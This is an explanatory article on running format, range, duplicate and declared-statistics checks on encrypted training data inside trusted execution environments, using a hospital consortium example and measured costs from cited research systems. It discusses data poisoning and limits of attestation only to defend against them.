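# Schema, range, duplicate and declared-statistics checks on sealed training data

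## What is a sealed training contribution, and what can go wrong with it?

A sealed training contribution is a dataset that an organisation, the contributor, encrypts before handing it over to train a shared machine-learning model. Only an approved program inside protected hardware can read the data. This lets several contributors contribute data to one model while each keeps its records secret from the others, from whoever trains the model and from the owner of the computers used for training.

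The arrangement suits records that are more useful combined than separate but that privacy law makes hard to share. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model on all their patients' health records. The pooled records would cover a broader population than any one hospital treats, but rules such as HIPAA, the American health information law, tightly restrict what the hospitals may share with each other or with a company that trains the model for them.

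From here on, we use a simplified version of that example. Each hospital contributes a table with one row per patient and four columns: age in years, weight in kilograms, the level of a blood marker, and an outcome label. The label is 1 if the patient later developed the disease and 0 if not. The model has to predict the label from the other three columns.

Hospitals in this position mostly pool their data in an ordinary commercial cloud, with access controls, logging and a data-use agreement. This works, but it requires trust in the cloud provider, as Allen and colleagues point out. Federated learning avoids pooling by having each hospital train on its own premises and send out only updates to the model. It uses a good deal of network traffic and, by Allen and colleagues' account, loses some accuracy. Protected hardware is meant to keep the simplicity of pooling without requiring hospitals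 to trust the people who run the pool.

### Enclaves, attestation and keys

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. In *Trusted execution environments*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, defines a TEE as an area where outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code that works on them. Outsiders include the computer's own operating system and the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. Enclave memory holds only encrypted data, and according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the keys are stored in dedicated hardware that no software can read out. An administrator who copies the memory therefore cannot read the data.

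An enclave is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading the sealed data, but it can fail. The ICO warns of side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or from the pattern of memory accesses. In 2025 researchers disclosed two physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets using a device placed between the memory modules and their slots. Both require physical access to the machine, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes, so a well-guarded data centre is a reasonable defence. A hospital that uses an enclave still trusts the chip's manufacturer and whoever controls access to the building.

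Attestation lets a hospital check what software is running inside an enclave. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the input changes. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a version for joint training on farm data in which the measurement covers the virtual machine, the kernel, the boot configuration and the deployed program. The hardware then signs a report containing the measurement. The signature leads back to a certificate from the chip's vendor, so neither the cloud operator nor the enclave's owner can forge the report. The hospital compares the reported hash with the hash of a program that it or a specialist it hired has already read line by line. If the two match, the enclave is running the program the hospital approved.

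The hospital releases its key only after that. It has already encrypted its table locally and uploaded the file to ordinary storage, which doesn't need to be trusted because nobody can read the file without the key. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes Citadel++, a system whose key service also runs in an enclave. Contributors attest the key service, then deposit their keys and the agreed settings for the training session. The service attests the enclaves that will do the training and gives them the keys only if they run the right code with the agreed settings.

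The big cloud companies offer key release as a product. *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes Microsoft's version, in which the customer attaches a release policy to a key when creating it. AWS compares the measurements in an enclave's signed report with those in the key's policy and refuses to use the key if they differ. Changing even one line of the training program changes its hash, so the data stay encrypted.

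Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google now trains language models for its Android keyboard in this way. Phones upload encrypted training data. Each upload is bound to an access policy that contains the full text of the program allowed to process it, and Google publishes the policy in a public log before any phone uploads data. The system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days for one Japanese model. The Google engineers who operate the pipeline cannot read the uploads and get only the results that the published program releases. The largest models so far have had 10 million parameters, and a model for a four-column table would fit within that limit.

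These mechanisms all concern the program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's enclaves, states: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Attestation proves even less about the data the code will run on.

### Nobody can open the file

The secrecy that persuades a hospital to join also stops the organisation training the model from opening the file and looking, which is the ordinary way to find bad data. *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a post by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that an organisation that cannot look at the data cannot judge their quality or even know whether they are in the right format. The post concerns federated learning, in which the data stay with their owners, rather than enclaves,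 but the same problem arises in enclaves because the analyst who would normally inspect the data has no access to them there either.

Suppose Hospital C exports its patients' weights in pounds instead of kilograms. An analyst who could see the table would quickly notice that the average weight is 165 and call the hospital. Inside an enclave, no analyst sees the table, and the training program accepts 165 as readily as 75. Training runs without an error, and the model learns from weights that are more than twice what they should be.

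Sikha Pentyala, one of the prize-winning researchers whom the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and NIST interviewed, observed that work on federated learning is almost entirely about the training step, while data scientists spend much of their time on tasks such as cleaning data and handling missing values. Very little research covers how to do these tasks when a data scientist at one site cannot see another site's data. The joint British and American competition she won did not test this either, because its organisers supplied clean data in a format agreed beforehand, distributed identically across the participants, with no invalid or poisoned records. Data from real hospitals comes with none of these guarantees, and hospitals also differ in whom they treat.

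Enclaves also make it hard to inspect data interactively, as Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe in *INTCC*. Attestation covers the enclave's initial state, so a command typed in later runs code that nobody has measured and that could copy patient records out. Designers of enclave software therefore block interactive access. Confidential Containers, a widely supported open-source framework, disables in production the tool that operators normally use to step inside a running program, and ordinary debuggers cannot be used either. Yet people who train models want to look at the odd samples when a model goes wrong, and analysts rarely know in advance all the code they will need to run.

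Bing and colleagues propose splitting the enclave into two parts. One takes the human's commands, and the other handles the data and releases only what a policy permits. Their prototype slows data analysis by less than 17 per cent and the fine-tuning of language models by less than 5 per cent. This is an improvement for the analyst, who can ask for summaries and change her analysis as she goes, but it does not allow her to read the patients' rows.

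In the standard arrangement, someone has to write the inspection as a program before knowing what is wrong with the data, and the contributors have to approve that program along with the rest of the code. Such a test is a blind check, meaning that it runs on data no person sees and only the result leaves the enclave.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and attacks

Bad data reach the enclave for different reasons, and the reason affects how hard they are to catch. In a consortium of hospitals, most problems would probably come from mistakes, such as Hospital C's use of pounds. Another example is a truncated export, where the database stops writing at row 10,000 and every patient admitted after June is missing from a table that otherwise looks correct.

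Data can contain many mistakes even when anyone can inspect it. In *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) manually checked the 1,000 images that a public face dataset listed under one actor's name. Only 49.7 per cent showed him, 24.3 per cent clearly showed someone else, and the remaining links were dead. One actor is a small sample, and dead links are more a nuisance than an error, but sabotage isn't needed to explain results like these.

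A contributor may take a dishonest shortcut without meaning to harm the model. A hospital that promised 5,000 patients but has only 3,200 might copy rows, change some patients' weights by a kilogram, or invent patients. Chen and colleagues mention that owners may want to sell access to their datasets through marketplaces, and contributors have a reason to pad their data wherever payment or standing depends on the number of records. Allen and colleagues raise the same worry about a patient who uploads her own health record as a document, because the recipient cannot tell whether she has altered it or made it up. Someone who pads a table wants to pass the record count and will put in about as much effort as that takes.

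An attacker wants to change the trained model, and does so by deliberately corrupting the training data, which is called poisoning. The cruder form of poisoning simply makes the model worse, for instance by swapping the outcome labels of sick and healthy patients. The subtler form plants a backdoor, so that the model performs normally on ordinary inputs and goes wrong only on a pattern the attacker chose. In the attack Gu and colleagues used for their tests, a face-recognition model identified the person in any photograph with a small stamp in the corner as the same actor. In the hospitals' table, the pattern might be a rare combination of age, weight and blood marker that the model learns to classify as healthy from records that could each, taken alone, belong to a real patient.

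The attacker may be someone other than the hospital. Gu and colleagues allow for honest contributors with poor security, who unknowingly submit poisoned records through the proper channel after an intruder takes over their computers.

The difference between these cases is motive, which the table doesn't record. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and NIST note that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data. An average weight of 165 looks the same whether a clerk forgot to convert the column's units or a saboteur multiplied the values. A check can therefore justify rejecting a contribution, but not accusing anyone.

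### The limits of a valid seal

Cryptography can verify where a contribution came from, which is easy to mistake for a broader guarantee. CalTrain, a system that Gu and colleagues built at IBM, is an early example. Each contributor encrypts its data with its own key using AES-GCM, which also produces an authentication tag, a short code that only a holder of the key can compute for that exact file. The contributor attests the enclave and sends it the key over a secure connection. The program in the enclave verifies the tag before using the data. If someone altered the data in transit or an outsider inserted a different file, verification fails and the program discards the batch.

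So Hospital C's table arrives exactly as Hospital C sent it, in pounds. Gu and colleagues write that authentication "does not prevent poisoned and mislabeled data" from authorized contributors. They add that encryption makes the problem worse because only the owner can view the contents. Allen and colleagues make the same distinction using a weather report. One can prove that the report came from a particular website without proving that it is raining in New York.

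CalTrain's own remedy comes after training. For each training record, the system stores the label, the contributor, a hash, and a fingerprint, which is the list of numbers the trained network computes for that record just before its final layer. When a user finds a wrong prediction, it searches the training records with the same label for the fingerprints closest to that of the misclassified input. It then identifies the contributors of those records, who have to hand over the originals, and the hashes show whether these are the records they submitted. In one test with a stamped photograph of Ridley Scott, the nine nearest training images were all poisoned.

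That method is useful, but it can start only after someone notices a wrong prediction, which in a diagnostic model means a patient has already been misdiagnosed. It also depends on contributors being willing to unseal records they had reason to seal. The hardware has improved a great deal since 2018, although the meaning of a valid tag has not changed. CalTrain's enclaves had 128 megabytes of protected memory and could not use graphics processors, so Gu and colleagues designed the system to train the later layers of the network outside the enclave for speed. Citadel++ uses enclaves the size of a whole virtual machine, with graphics processors.

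### Four cheap checks before training

Chen and colleagues assume that enclaves can efficiently check whether datasets are trustworthy and useful without exposing them. Usefulness is the easier of the two to check. *Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors* (2025) describes a working pattern for such checks. The owner uploads sensor data with a description of its format, a program in an enclave assesses the data's quality, and the report comes out encrypted for the owner.

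Four checks can run on a hospital's table after decryption and before the first training step, provided that the results stay tied to the same table that the training program then uses. A format and schema check tests whether the table matches the schema, which sets out the agreed fields, types, permitted categories and required entries. A value-range check tests whether each number lies between agreed limits, and would catch a patient's age entered as 430. A duplicate check looks for records that repeat, either exactly or with small changes. A comparison with declared statistics recomputes figures such as the number of patients or their mean age and compares them with those in the manifest, the document in which the hospital described its dataset before handing it over.

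## How can a check run on data nobody may see, and what does its result prove?

A blind check uses an ordinary program, which Hospital C could run on its own computer in a second or two. But the other hospitals would then have to trust Hospital C to report the result truthfully. If the program runs in an enclave instead, the hardware signs the result, and nobody at Hospital C should be able to forge that signature. A few hashes then link the result to the table that the model trains on.

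Researchers call a signed statement of this kind a property attestation, because it concerns a property of data or a model, such as the share of women in a table. Ordinary attestation only identifies a program. Akkus, Rimac and Chen proposed in *PraaS* (2024) to offer property attestations as a service to data marketplaces, where buyers and sellers often have no reason to trust each other. Chen and colleagues cite this work when they assume that enclaves can check datasets.

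### From agreed rules to a signed result

The hospitals first agree on a checking program and a set of rules. The program reads a table and computes things about it. The rules contain the schema, the limits for each column and the tolerances for the declared statistics. The hospitals can write the rules into the program, so that changing a limit also changes the program's hash. Or they can keep the rules in a separate file and use one program for several projects, but then the signed result must also include the hash of the rules file. Citadel++ uses the second approach for its security policies. Its developers build the start-up software once with a default policy, and the hash of each session's policy goes into a spare field of the attestation report.

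Hospital C then computes a hash of its table and a hash of its manifest and sends both to the other hospitals. Each hash is a commitment, because Hospital C can't change the document without changing its hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the same method to fix a model's private inputs before the computation starts, so that a party can later confirm that the model used those inputs and no others. Committing to the manifest matters as much as committing to the table, because a hospital that promised 5,000 patients and delivered 3,200 could otherwise change the number in its manifest.

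*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* also claims that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. That is reasonable for a file with thousands of patients' measurements, which nobody could guess, but less so for a short manifest that the hospital wants to keep secret. Someone who suspects that the manifest lists 3,200 patients with a mean age of 61 can hash that guess and a few thousand others, then look for a match. Mixing a random number, called a salt, into the data before hashing prevents this. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) adds a salt to the commitments in its system for verifying joint training.

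*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) names the exactness of hashes as a key drawback of cryptographic approaches to disclosing training data, because a trivial change breaks the match even when the meaning stays the same. If someone at Hospital C opens the table in a spreadsheet and saves it again, the software may write 75 as 75.0. The patients and their weights are unchanged, but the table no longer matches the commitment, so the enclave will reject it. Hospital C therefore has to finish editing before it computes the hash.

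Next, the enclave must prove what it is running before Hospital C releases its key. To ensure that the proof is fresh, Hospital C sends the enclave a nonce, a random number used only once, and the hardware includes the nonce in the report it signs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that this prevents an operator from replaying a genuine report from an earlier session.

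The report may also cover only part of the machine. Chen and colleagues point out that when the enclave is a whole virtual machine, the report typically covers only the initial memory, which contains the firmware, and omits the operating system and the files that the firmware loads afterwards. Citadel++ closes this gap by placing the hashes of the operating system's kernel, its first file system and its start-up settings inside the firmware, which checks each component against its expected hash when loading it. The Citadel++ key service discards the hospitals' keys after passing them to the training enclaves, so the model's owner cannot start a second session on the same data without asking the hospitals again.

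The checking program uses the key to decrypt the table into the enclave's memory, hashes the decrypted bytes and compares the hash with the commitment. Only then does it parse the bytes into rows and columns. If it skips rows it cannot read, it might check only 4,990 patients in a file of 5,000, while a training program whose parser can read those rows trains on all 5,000, including ten that nobody checked. The hash would not reveal this mismatch, because both programs start from the same bytes. The hospitals can avoid the problem by using the same parser in both programs, or by having the checking program write out the parsed table and hash that for training.

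After the checks, the program writes a short record of the outcome. It puts a hash of this record in the attestation report's field for program-supplied data, then asks the hardware to sign the report. The signature then covers both the program's measurement and its output. The record should contain several items, and omitting any of them opens a way around the check.

| The signed result contains | What could happen without it |
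|---|---|
| The measurement of the checking program | An operator could use a program that passes every table without reading it |
| The hash of the rules | An operator could run the approved program with a weight limit of 10,000 kilograms |
| The hash of the dataset | A hospital could use the pass for a different table |
| The hash of the manifest | A hospital could change its declared statistics after the comparison |
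| The nonce | An operator could present an old result |
| The outcome of each check | The other hospitals could mistake a pass on format alone for a pass on everything |

The hospitals also have to decide how much detail to release, because a result contains information about patients. If it includes the oldest patient's age, and that age is 104, people in a small town may know who the patient is. The other hospitals mostly need to know whether the table passed. Hospital C also needs details such as which rows failed, so it can correct them. The program can publish the outcomes and encrypt the detailed report so that only Hospital C can read it.

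Finally, the training program has to enforce the check's result. It holds a list of dataset hashes with valid passes, hashes each table after decrypting it, and trains only on tables whose hashes are on the list.

### When the model trains on a different file

Suppose Hospital C converts its weights from pounds to kilograms and uploads the corrected table, but leaves the old one in storage. The checking program reads the corrected table and passes it. The training program looks up Hospital C's table by file name and gets the old one. The model is trained on weights in pounds, although everyone has a valid signed result for the table in kilograms. An attacker could do the same by submitting a clean table for the check and a poisoned one for training.

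The company that runs the storage cannot forge a table, but it can hand over the old one. Hospital C encrypted both files, so both authentication tags are valid, and only comparing hashes reveals the difference.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can arise even with a single file if a program reads the file from disk once to check it and again to train on it, because the machine's owner controls the disk and can change the file between the two reads. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that avoids the second read by replacing Python's file-opening function with one that reads the whole file into the enclave's memory and hashes it at the same time. All later steps use this copy, which the machine's owner cannot alter.

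Laminator lets a company prove facts about its model and training data to a regulator or customer without disclosing the data. It divides the work among several enclaves. A dataset enclave computes a distribution of the training data, such as the proportions of men and women, and signs it together with the dataset's hash. A training enclave trains the model and signs a statement containing the hashes of the model and the dataset it used. The regulator or customer can conclude that the model was trained on data with that distribution only if the dataset hash is the same in both signed statements.

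A customer who compares the two statements finds a mismatch only after training. That is early enough for a regulator, but hospitals that have paid for the training would rather find out beforehand, so the training program should itself compare the hashes before its first step. Running the checks and the training in one enclave, on one copy of the data in memory, is simpler still.

Laminator also restricts which statements each enclave may sign, because a genuine signature from genuine hardware proves little if the program that requested it was written for another purpose. The verifying software holds a list that pairs each program's measurement with a template of the statements that program may sign, and it rejects anything else. In the hospitals' case, a program approved to count patients could not produce a valid pass for the range check. The templates do not allow ordinary decimal numbers,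 which computers can round in different ways, so a mean age of 61.4 must be written as text.

### The cost of checking in an enclave

Duddu and colleagues measured how much time this adds. One of their datasets was a 2-megabyte table from the 1994 US census, with 24,000 training records and 42 columns. Hashing the table took about 6 milliseconds and producing the attestation about 30, which together added 0.36 per cent to the running time. With 100 megabytes of face images, the attestation still took about 30 milliseconds, because the hardware signs a short hash whatever the size of the data. Hashing took 1.1 seconds, and the two steps together added 2.05 per cent.

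These percentages are low partly because preparing the data took so long. On the census table, preparation took nearly 10 seconds, while counting the men and women took 4 milliseconds. Signing the result took about seven times as long as the count. The percentages also leave out the overhead of the enclave itself, since Duddu and colleagues compared their system with the same work in an enclave without hashing or signing. Neither point should worry the hospitals, because a table of 5,000 patients and four columns takes up perhaps 100 kilobytes, and a few hundredths of a second per hospital is far less than the time it takes to agree on the rules.

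Costs rise when the data don't fit in memory. Collections of text for training language models can exceed 800 gigabytes, so training programs usually leave them on disk and fetch records as they need them, often in random order. The machine's owner then has the whole training run in which to tamper with the disk. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, a successor to Laminator by an overlapping team, deal with this by hashing every record at the moment the program fetches it. An ordinary hash of the sequence would come out differently for every random order, so they use a multiset hash. The program hashes each record r together with its position in the dataset, treats the result as a number, and multiplies all the numbers modulo a large prime q:

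H = h(r₁, 1) × h(r₂, 2) × … × h(rₙ, n) mod q

H is a product, so it does not depend on the order in which training draws the records. Including each record's position catches an attacker who supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 12. The checking program may have used an ordinary hash, whose value differs from H, so PAL\*M can also sign a statement that both hashes come from the same dataset.

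Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on the kind of task that matters here, computing a distribution over a large collection of books, and found it slow when the collection was on disk. Hashing and signing raised the time from 332 minutes to 577, an increase of 74 per cent. They report the overhead as 42.5 per cent because they divide the added time by the longer total. With the collection in memory, hashing and signing added only about four seconds to a run of 339 minutes. Training a small language model on the same collection took only about 6 per cent longer. Hashing takes roughly 2.5 milliseconds per record in either case, but the training program takes 43 milliseconds per record and the program that computes the distribution takes less than 4. So for very large datasets, hashing can take a large share of the time needed for a check that does little computation per record. The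 same signed result can serve every later use of the dataset, so the hashing doesn't have to be repeated each time.

Another drawback of a hash that the program accumulates as it reads is that the program cannot compare H with the expected value until it has read every record. By then the model has already trained on any record that someone changed. VerifiableFL detects a change sooner by using a Merkle tree. It splits the disk into blocks, hashes each block, hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one hash is left. That hash, with the salt added, serves as the commitment. The system can then verify a single block with a handful of hashes before the program uses it. However, in a test by Guo and colleagues, a disk protected in this way delivered data 62 per cent more slowly than an unprotected one.

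### Cleaning steps that run after start-up

Hospitals rarely train on a raw export. Someone first has to convert units, remove patients who withdrew their consent and decide how to handle missing values. Each step produces a new table with a new hash, so a pass for the raw export doesn't apply to the cleaned table. The hospitals can solve most of this by checking the table after cleaning it. But they may also want evidence that a particular step took place, which a check on the final table may not provide. For example, a table from which Hospital C has removed the patients who withdrew looks just like one in which nobody withdrew.

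An attestation made at start-up cannot provide this evidence. Guo and colleagues explain that it records the code in memory when the enclave is deployed and typically contains no hash of the dataset, which may not be available yet. Suppose the approved software contains one function that cleans a table and another that trains on it. The machine's operator can start this software, obtain a valid attestation, and then send the raw table straight to the training function. The attestation is the same as if the cleaning had run.

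VerifiableFL produces a signed record each time a step finishes, containing the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs and the measurement of its code. For Hospital C, the cleaning record would have the raw table's hash, A, as its input and the cleaned table's hash, B, as its output. The training record would have B and the starting model's hash as inputs and the updated model's hash as its output. An auditor can trace the finished model back to the raw tables by matching input hashes in one record to output hashes in another, without opening the data. If Hospital C trains on the raw table, its training record has A as an input instead of B, and the auditor sees that the model did not use the cleaned table.

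Each record proves that a step ran at least once on the listed data, but not that anyone used the output. Hospital C could clean its table, file the record and train on the raw table anyway, and the auditor would notice only by comparing the hashes. A blind check can be another step in the same chain, with the cleaned table as its input and the check's outcome as its output.

Guo and colleagues built the system for federated learning, where nobody needs to hide the data from the machine's operator. They therefore run the steps in what they call exclaves, which protect code and data from alteration but not from being read. The signing key stays in a separate security processor, so an operator who reads all of an exclave's memory still cannot forge a record. Hospitals that pool their tables also need secrecy, so they would have to produce the same records inside ordinary enclaves. Exclaves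 require changes to the chip manufacturer's firmware that the researchers couldn't make, so their prototype imitates the missing part in software on existing AMD hardware, with slightly weaker guarantees.

In tests with six models, the most VerifiableFL slowed training was 11 per cent compared with training without any protection, for LeNet, a small image-recognition network. Ordinary confidential virtual machines, without the records, slowed LeNet by 7 per cent and the other models by up to 4 per cent. The records and the separate machines that produce them therefore account for between one and six percentage points, depending on the model. Most of this seems to come from moving the model between the machines. Signing a record took 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds.

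The researchers also tested a cleaning step, in which a small language model removed abusive passages from each participant's text before training. It took 257 seconds per participant and added 2 per cent to the training time of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. For simulated records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds of training, the audit took 19 seconds to verify the signatures and connect the records. Checking a four-column table would take far less time than the cleaning step did.

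### What a signed result proves

A valid signed result proves that this code gave this output on these bytes. Any other conclusion the hospitals want to draw from it depends on something outside the signature.

A check's result is reliable only if its code is correct. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a training method that protects privacy by adding noise. An attestation can confirm that the company used the method, but not that the programmer implemented it properly. Similarly, a checking program might read a patient's missing weight as zero and pass it because someone set the lower limit at zero. The signature on that result would still be valid. To catch such errors, the hospitals can test the program before approving it, using invented tables with planted mistakes. Everyone can look at these tables because they contain no patient data.

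The data must also describe real patients, but neither the signed result nor an authentication tag can show that they do. If Hospital C invents 1,800 patients with plausible ages, weights and blood markers, the enclave hashes the table, runs the checks and signs the passing result just as it would for a genuine table. Guo and colleagues say they do not try to detect data poisoned before training began. Their system can show that the participants ran an agreed defence against poisoning and that nobody changed the dataset afterwards.

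Evidence about the world has to come from someone with access to it. Laminator therefore accepts certificates from trusted outside organisations for facts that no program can compute, such as where a dataset came from. An auditor could visit Hospital C, compare a random sample of 200 rows with the patients' files, and sign a certificate that contains the table's hash. Anyone could then combine the certificate with the result of the blind check, because both contain the same hash. The hospitals would be trusting the auditor for the certificate and the hardware for the result of the blind check.

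A pass also doesn't show how many attempts it took. The contributors approve the checking program, so they can generally also run it on their own computers, and a hospital can correct its table until the program accepts it. This is the best use of the program for an honest hospital, since it catches weights entered in pounds before anyone else has to, but it also lets a dishonest hospital find out how much padding the rules tolerate.

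The hospitals can reproduce these results. In their paper on *CACTEE*, a system that certifies confidential datasets, models and software, Akkus and Rimac (2026) distinguish lasting properties like these from ephemeral ones, such as where a computation ran or how much energy it used. If the hospitals later disagree about Hospital C's table, they can run the same program on it again in a new enclave and use the hash to check whether Hospital C has supplied the same file. This works only if Hospital C has kept the file and releases a key for it.

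Published attacks have extracted signing keys from some enclaves. Anyone with such a key can sign a passing result for a check that never ran, so a signed result is only as trustworthy as the hardware and the people who guard that hardware. Cryptographic proofs can establish some of the same facts about ranges and distributions without an enclave, but they generally take more computation.

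## What do format and schema checks catch?

A format and schema check catches tables that the training program would fail to read, or would read differently from how the hospital intended. It compares the table with the agreed schema and needs no knowledge of medicine. The tests run in order because each depends on the ones before it. For example, a program can't count the blanks in the weight column until it has found the column.

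### Six tests, in order

First the file has to parse, meaning the program can split its bytes into rows and columns. Suppose Hospital D is in Germany, writes 75.5 kilograms as 75,5 and separates its columns with commas. The parser finds one field too many in the row, and the check stops there. A truncated export is harder to catch, because a plain text file cut off right after row 10,000 is still a valid file with fewer patients.

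Next, the program looks for the required columns by name. A hospital's file fails this check if its weight column is called "wt". This is inconvenient, but much better than identifying columns by position, which can cause the program to read weights as ages.

The third test covers types and encodings. An entry of "75 kg" is text, so it fails in a column of numbers. An encoding is the rule for storing characters as bytes. If two hospitals store an accented drug name under different encodings, the model may treat it as two drugs.

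Each category must then come from the agreed list. If the outcome label must be 0 or 1, the check rejects data from a hospital that codes healthy patients as 1 and sick ones as 2, but accepts data from a hospital that swaps 0 and 1. Small spelling changes also matter, because a program that compares text exactly treats each spelling as a different category. Song and He (2021), in *Auto-Validate*, mention a column of language codes in which "en-us" silently became "en-US".

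The fifth test looks for repeated identifiers. The hospitals' table has no identifiers, so the hospitals would have to add a column with a random code for each patient, and the training program would ignore that column. A repeated code often means that the export combined two database tables wrongly and listed one patient several times. Someone who pads a table with copied rows can pass this test by giving each copy a new code.

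Finally, the program counts missing entries and compares the count with a limit, say 5 per cent of weights. This works only if missing entries are left blank. In *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Colyer describes an outage at Google that began when a request for data started failing for some records and returned the error code -1. The column held whole numbers, so -1 looked normal. The faulty records later became training data, and the model learned to predict -1. A range check with a lower limit of zero would have caught the error.

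Images and text need the same tests in a different form.

| Test | Hospitals' table | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file parses | Bytes split into rows and columns | File decodes into pixels | Bytes are valid in the agreed character set |
| Required parts exist | Four named columns | An image and its label | Named fields, such as question and answer |
| Types match | Numbers in number columns | Agreed width, height and number of colour channels | Length between agreed limits |
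| Categories are on the list | Label is 0 or 1 | Diagnosis from an agreed list | Language code from an agreed list |
| Identifiers are unique | One code per patient | One code per scan | One code per document |
| Few entries are missing | Blanks below a limit | Few scans without a label | Few empty documents |

Medical images can fail format and schema checks even when nobody has tampered with them. *CADRE* (Hiniduma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that pool MRI scans from different machines, whose files differ in format, resolution and quality. If experts agree on a format and a resolution, a program can flag the scans that don't fit. But these checks miss a stamp that an attacker adds to the corner of a photograph, because the image keeps the same dimensions and channels.

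### Who writes the schema?

The hospitals can write the schema for a four-column table by hand in a few minutes. For a table with hundreds of columns, software can write a first draft. TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library from Google, computes statistics on an earlier dataset and infers a schema from them, including each column's type, how often it is filled in and which values occur. In the library's online documentation, its developers strongly advise users to review this draft and add what they know about the data. The library then computes the same statistics for each new batch and reports any departure from the schema as an anomaly.

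Google engineers presented the method in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019). According to Colyer's summary, the method ran on more than 700 of the company's machine-learning pipelines. Engineers treat the schema like source code, reviewing changes and recording every version. When a value is not on the list, the software flags it and an engineer decides whether to add it. In one 30-day period, the teams fixed most of the anomalies the software found.

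This procedure relies on a person at two points, and an enclave prevents her from seeing the data at both. She can't look at the earlier data to judge whether the draft makes sense, and even the draft may reveal too much to show her, since a list of every diagnosis in Hospital C's table would include the rare ones. Later, when the program reports an anomaly, she can't look at the surrounding rows to find out whether a new value is a typing error or a real category.

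The hospitals can recover part of this. Each can draft a schema from its own table, have its own staff review it and share only the rules. When the program reports an anomaly, staff at the hospital that supplied the table can look it up in the original. But that hospital wants its table to pass, so the others still lack an independent opinion.

Inferred rules need human review, because without it they can raise many false alarms. Song and He tested unreviewed rules on production data at Microsoft. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation raised false alarms on more than 90 per cent of text columns, and Deequ, Amazon's equivalent, on more than 20 per cent. For example, TensorFlow Data Validation inferred that a column of dates from March 2019 may contain only the dates it had already seen, so it would reject "Apr 01 2019" as an error. The comparison is a little unfair to Google's library, because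 its developers say not to use it without review.

Auto-Validate, Song and He's alternative, describes text by its pattern. A pattern of "Mar", two digits and "2019" fits the March dates but would reject April dates. A pattern of three letters, two digits and four digits fits both and is about right. It is hard to find a pattern that is neither too narrow nor too broad, because even a simple column of dates and times fits about 3.3 billion possible patterns. Auto-Validate chooses one using similar columns elsewhere in the company's data.

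Hospitals in a new consortium have no such collection, though they could take the patterns for dates and standard medical codes from published specifications. Patterns work less well for natural language, such as company or department names, which appeared in about a third of the text columns that Song and He sampled. A pattern also describes only form, so the date pattern accepts "Xyz 99 2019" too.

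A schema can also expose faults in the training program, without any patient data. Google generates random records that obey the schema and runs the training code on them. Colyer gives the example of code that takes the logarithm of a number, which fails if the schema allows zero or negative values. About 6 per cent of these test runs found an error, and a few hundred random records were often enough. The hospitals should probably do this before anyone releases a key, because a crash is much easier to investigate outside an enclave than inside one.

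### How often do real tables fail?

CADRE, the system that Hiniduma and colleagues built, comes close to a blind check. It is made for federated learning, so each participant runs the agreed rules on its own data and shares only a report of the results. If the data break a rule, CADRE can apply an agreed remedy, such as deleting duplicates, and test again. Hiniduma and colleagues tested it on six datasets with seven kinds of problem, including noise, duplicates, outliers and numbers stored at needlessly high precision. Nearly all the data met the rules afterwards. The exception was a participant whose patients all belonged to one ethnic group, so CADRE had no second group to balance them against.

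These results are weak evidence of how often hospitals' data are faulty, because Hiniduma and colleagues planted most of the faults themselves, for example by duplicating 20 per cent of the records and adding noise to 90 per cent. They also stopped before training, so they did not measure whether the remedies improved any model. Automatic repair would need care in an enclave, since it changes the table and therefore its hash. It seems simpler to report the fault to the hospital and let its staff correct the table.

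The best evidence on real fault rates comes from PCORnet, an American research network whose members keep their patient records on their own premises. A coordinating centre sends each member a program, and the member runs it on its database and returns only summaries. *Evaluating Foundational Data Quality in the National Patient-Centered Clinical Research Network (PCORnet®)* (Qualls, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) reports the first round of checks, in 2016. Of the 64 databases that completed the round, 42 had at least one format or schema error when the program first ran.

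| Fault | Databases with the fault at first, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Values outside the specification | 17 |
| Missing entries where the rules forbid them | 13 |
| Errors in the columns that identify records | 11 |
| A field with the wrong type, length or name | 2 |
| A required table absent | 2 |
| A required field absent | 1 |
| An expected table empty | 1 |

So members mostly got the structure right and made their mistakes in the entries. All seven counts fell to zero by the end, but databases had to reach zero to complete the round. Another 18 did not complete it, so the first-run failure rate for all 82 may well have been higher. These databases had 188 required fields, so a hospital filling in a four-column table has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

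Corrections also took time. Members of 53 of the 64 databases refreshed their data at least once, some as many as four times, and the round ended three months late. Hospitals that plan a joint training run should expect several versions of each table, each requiring a new commitment.

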